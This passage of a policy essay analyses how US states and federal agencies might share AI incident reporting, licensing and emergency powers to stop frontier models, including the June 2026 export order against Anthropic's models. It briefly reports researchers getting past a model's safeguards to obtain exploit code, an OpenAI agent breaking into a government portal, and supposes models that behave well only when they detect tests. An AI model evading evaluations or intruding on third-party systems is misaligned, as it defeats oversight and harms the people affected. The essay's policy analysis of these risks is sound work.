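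Under both systems, a rough warning comes first and the facts later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A pipeline company can't use that excuse, because nobody expects its first call to be complete. The state AI laws let a developer amend its report but don't require a fuller one, so a company could comply with a vague paragraph and never explain the cause.

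### Where the report should go

A developer could report an incident separately to each state, once to a federal office that shares reports with the states, or to one state that passes the report to a federal pool, as Ohio does for radioactive materials.

Separate reports are not very burdensome, since each is a few sentences long, but they leave each office knowing only what it has received. The California text in AGORA's database lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, and Illinois's act is similar. Neither mentions other states. Only New York's office is clearly allowed to send reports to any other government body. If an engineer reported a problem to Illinois and a customer reported a related one to California, it's quite possible that nobody would connect the two.

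Having states collect reports and the federal government pool them solves that, and it works for hospitals because they are spread across the country. But many of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so if each reported to its home state, California would receive most of the reports and most other states would receive none. A developer could also avoid reporting by moving its headquarters to a state with no reporting law, unless a federal office took reports from companies in those states, as the NRC does.

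Federal intake has an advantage in speed. A report of a cyberattack or a stolen model is mostly useful to people who can trace the attackers or warn the next target, and most of those people work for the federal government. Federal officials also have working contacts with agencies like the Australian Signals Directorate, and California officials don't. But receiving urgent reports requires a desk staffed at all hours. That takes about five people, which is a lot for a state to devote to a handful of reports a year. California and Illinois can avoid this problem because they assigned intake to emergency agencies that already run such desks, whereas New York assigned it to a financial regulator.

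Sharing a report with fewer offices also makes a leak less likely. Suppose each office that holds a report has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. With three offices the chance of a leak is about 3%, and with fifty it's about 40%. The harm from a leak depends on what the report contains, though. "An agent entered a third party's server on June 19" can safely go to fifty offices, while a description of the unpatched hole it used should go only to the people who need to fix it. The NRC does something similar. It publishes short notices of many accidents, including ones that states reported, but withholds security details. A common form with a brief notice for everyone and a restricted annex would do the same for AI.

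I doubt that any of these routes would do much about under-reporting, because in all of them the company decides whether an event qualifies.

Nuclear regulators have an outside check, since scrap yards with radiation detectors sometimes find sources that nobody had reported missing. AI has few comparable checks, and Services Australia learned of its own breach from OpenAI. Plainer definitions would help, as would giving more than one government the power to penalize failures to report. Employees could also report incidents, but the whistleblower sections in California and Illinois protect only a narrow group of them, and New York's act has no such section. The number of unreported incidents is still unknown because no state has published a count.

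The remaining danger is that the federal office receives a report and does nothing with it, a realistic worry after the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. If companies reported to the states separately, the states would already have the information, but with a federal intake they would need a reliable way to get copies. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, but under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so the states could be left waiting if the regulations were never written.

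California's acceptance clause has a similar weakness. The state must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule stops being equivalent, but equivalence depends on what the rule requires, not on whether federal officials read the reports. California could accept a sound federal rule, stop receiving reports itself, and have no clear trigger for withdrawing if federal officials ignored the reports they received.

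New York's extra sentence fixes most of this. If Congress set up one federal intake and required developers to send each brief notice to every participating state at the same time, a federal official could still ignore a report but couldn't keep it from those states. Each state could then warn its hospitals and power companies the same day. The owner of the affected system should also receive the notice at the same time, whether it is in the United States or abroad.

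## Dividing licensing and the power to stop a model

A state that learns of an AI incident can warn its hospitals and power companies, but it has no clear authority to shut down the model responsible. People tend to call any such authority "licensing", but the word covers four separate powers: registering a developer, approving a model before its release, restricting who may receive it, and ordering the developer to withdraw it.

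| Power | Who holds it now | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a developer | New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers must say who owns them, under acts that take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Approving a model before release | Nobody | Federal testing is voluntary |
| Restricting who may receive a model | US Commerce Department | Export law fits a model's weights fairly well and its use online much less well |
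| Ordering a model withdrawn | Nobody by statute | The Commerce Department once achieved it through export law, and a judge might order it under general state law |

### Registering developers

The FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would add a federal register of large frontier developers. A large frontier developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. The statement would name the company's offices, main owners and contact people. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of the companies that had filed, but could not reject a filing. A company that didn't file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, and state attorneys general could sue for the money.

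A register shows a regulator which companies exist and whom to contact at any hour. It can't make a model safer, so there is little reason for several governments to keep one. The July bill would probably displace the New York and Illinois filings, but neither state would lose much if it could still identify the companies it charges to fund its AI office.

### No approval before release

No current US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Federal testing before release under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), though the proposed MONITOR Act would require a federal licence.

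The government can still influence a release by asking. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is hard to refuse when the same government has just forced a rival's models offline.

### The export order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

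On paper, the order therefore restricted who could receive the models, but in practice it withdrew them. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) describes the penalty Commerce threatened. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

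Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

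Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and all eight could reproduce the code that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Outsiders had little evidence for judging the dispute, because both sides had an interest in their own version and the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

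The dispute ended within three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also refused more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quickly report serious safeguard failures and supply computing for government research. Congress had not voted on any of these commitments, though they resemble conditions a licensing law might impose.

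The order's legal basis was weak. Export law lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The government also had to show that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received the model's technology. But the user never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce had said in 2016 that merely being able to access technology doesn't count as receiving it.

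The government's best reply is that a rival could distill Fable by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory was plausible for the weights and perhaps for particular dangerous answers, but much less so for all use of the model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreign use of controlled technology over the internet, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left judges little time to settle the question.

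### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the July bill would replace this improvised power with a defined one. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to write down the facts and main reasons behind the finding, and the order would have to state what would end it.

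The procedure has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement, but the Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. A final order requires the full written finding. The table shows the procedure for a developer that waits until the last day to request a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
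| 3 | Deadline for Commerce to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

At the hearing, Commerce would have to hand over the information it relied on and show "adequate evidence" for the order. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, so a developer could end it sooner by asking for an earlier hearing. Each renewal of a final order would last up to 90 days and need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

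Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review these orders, and it could set a final order aside only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order before Commerce issued a final one. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so Commerce could issue a very similar order under the bill without a judge ever examining the evidence. Congress could fix this by letting the court suspend a provisional order that plainly lacked support.

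The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million, a significant sum even for the largest companies. Anyone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The required finding is easier to make than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. A Secretary could argue that a very capable model presents such a risk on the day its developer finishes training it, even if no disaster is close. Judges might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", although the bill's definition is a reason not to.

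The bill also makes section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision seems aimed at orders like the one in June but would not reliably prevent them. Commerce could say it was acting to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, roughly the reason it gave for acting against Anthropic, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

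### Could a state still stop a model?

California, New York and Illinois can fine developers under their frontier laws, but those laws contain no procedure for ordering a model off the market. A state attorney general would have to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to stop the developer, under more general law. For example, the attorney general could use consumer protection law if the developer misled customers about safety, or public nuisance law, which prohibits unreasonable interference with public health or safety.

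Nuisance law is unpredictable when the source of the harm is a product. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its part in the opioid crisis, but in 2021 the state's supreme court threw the award out because it held that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That case concerned thousands of deaths that had already happened, whereas a state trying to prevent a first AI disaster would have to persuade a judge that one was likely, using whatever test results it could obtain.

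An injunction would also have little effect outside the state. A developer can refuse customers by billing address or internet location more easily than by nationality, so it could probably stop serving one state and continue serving the other 49. This would block most ordinary users in that state, but it would hardly slow someone building a weapon, who could drive to the next state or disguise their location online.

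The July bill would bar states from requiring developers to register a model or get approval for it where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. It would not bar an injunction under a general law, and its rule about exclusive powers binds only federal officials. A developer would still argue that a state was obstructing a federal choice, as Honda did over airbags. That argument would be strong if Commerce had examined the model and decided to lift an order, and weak if Commerce had never examined it.

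A state has more certain power over the people who use a model. It can forbid its own agencies to buy the model and set conditions on its use in hospitals and schools. The July bill's savings clause would preserve both powers. A state ban wouldn't eliminate the model, but it could keep a model found to be unsafe out of the state's hospitals within days.

### Counting the approvers

A second approver might catch the first one's mistake, but adding approvers also makes it more likely that one of them wrongly refuses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approver wrongly blocks a safe model 5% of the time and misses a dangerous one 40% of the time, that they make their mistakes independently, and that a developer needs all of them to agree.

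| Approvers | Chance that at least one blocks a safe model | Chance that all miss a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | Almost zero |

The value of each extra approver falls quickly. If developers submit 1,000 models and 10 are dangerous, adding a second approver stops about 2.4 more dangerous models and blocks about 47 more safe ones, or roughly 20 safe models for each dangerous one. Adding a fifth blocks about 260 more safe models for each extra dangerous one it stops. A second approver looks worthwhile if a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, since wrongly blocking a model usually means only lost money and time. A fifth would be much harder to justify, and a fiftieth harder still.

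Letting a majority decide doesn't help much. If blocking a release took objections from two of three approvers, they would wrongly block a safe model less than 1% of the time but let a dangerous one through 35% of the time, which is barely better than a single approver.

These figures assume that approvers fail independently, which is doubtful. State offices would read the same documents from the same developer, hire from the same small pool of specialists and probably copy their tests from CAISI. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every office's tests, just as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory emissions tests and passed them.

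Suppose that half of each approver's 40% failure rate comes from dangerous models that no approver could catch, and the rest from ordinary, independent mistakes. Two approvers would then both miss a dangerous model 25% of the time instead of 16%, and even fifty would miss it 20% of the time. Shared methods would also make wrongful refusals overlap, so the 92% in the table is probably too high. But state offices could still refuse for local political reasons unrelated to test results, and there would be many such reasons across fifty offices.

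A second approver, like a second evaluator, is worth having mainly if it uses different tests. One joint state team with its own funding could be more independent of the federal office than fifty state offices that all rely on the same federal benchmark.

### Three ways to divide the power

| | Federal approval only | State permits with a federal veto | Registration plus emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
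| **Who can stop a model** | One federal office, before release | Any state whose permit it needs, or the federal office | The Commerce Secretary, at any time |
| **Delay for a safe model** | Every release waits for one office | Every release waits for the slowest office | None unless Commerce issues an order |
| **If the federal office is weak** | Dangerous models get through | States may still refuse | Nobody issues an order |
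| **Undercutting between states** | None | Likely if developers can choose the state | None |
| **Models used only inside the company** | Only if the law covers them | Only if the law covers them | Covered |

The United States relies on federal approval alone for reactor safety. The same approach to AI would give developers a single set of rules, but it would depend on one office being competent and honest. It might also miss a large part of the danger. Information Age reported that the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 was an internal one, so a licence to release a model would not have applied to it.

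State permits with a federal veto are the worst of the three arrangements for frontier AI. The arrangement comes from Title V of the Clean Air Act, under which a state issues a factory's operating permit and the EPA can object. That works because each factory is in one state. A frontier model is sold in all fifty, so either every state issues a permit, which leads to the problem in the previous table, or one state's permit counts everywhere. If a developer could pick the state, it would pick one that approved everything, and a federal veto would help only if federal staff had time to read the permits.

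Registration plus emergency orders delays nobody in ordinary times, and under the July bill an order could also cover internal use. But the Secretary has to learn of a danger before acting on it. That information would come from incident reports and from the verification organizations that the bill would license, so a weakness in either would weaken the emergency power. Developers would remain responsible for containing a model during tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for containment language in August after the Hugging Face hack.

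An emergency order also can't recall weights that a developer has already published. The July bill would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights would keep their copies. Congress could require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and rely on emergency orders for models that stay on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still shut them down.

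States could have a part in this arrangement without issuing permits. The bill lets only the U.S. attorney general enforce an emergency order and gives states no formal way to request one. Giving states a right to petition the Secretary for an order, with a written answer due within a few days, would add little burden. It would also create a record if the Secretary ignored a warning that turned out to be right.

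### Arguments over licensing itself

Under a law that requires approval before release, the developer must show that a model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power the government must show that it is dangerous. This difference matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual for a new model. Supporters of approval think a model whose safety is in doubt should wait, because delaying a release does limited harm, while a stolen or misused model might do a great deal.

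Some developers accept part of this case. Days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessment had found too risky. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the four grounds on which he would allow a block: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. A large developer can afford an approval process more easily than a small rival, so it has a commercial interest in supporting one.

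The fear of favouritism became more concrete that month. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already cut Anthropic off from Pentagon work, publicly celebrated the order. Even if the administration was sincerely worried about Fable, a president who can withhold a licence has power over every company that needs one. That power would be greatest under an approval law, because the government could hurt a company by doing nothing.

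Licensing may also fail to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. A US licence has no effect on weights that a Chinese company has already put online. This objection is much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of the others, which is also the model most worth checking, so a licensing law would do best to cover only models well beyond what anyone can already download.

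Developers also change their models often. If Anthropic had needed approval for its new classifier, users would have waited longer for a safety improvement. An approval law would have to exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, and officials would have to decide which changes qualify.

A deadline would limit both delay and political pressure if models could go ahead unless the office gave written reasons against them within, say, 30 days. But an understaffed office would then approve models by default, as the EPA does when it fails to object to a factory's permit in time. With CAISI's $10 million budget, that would happen often.
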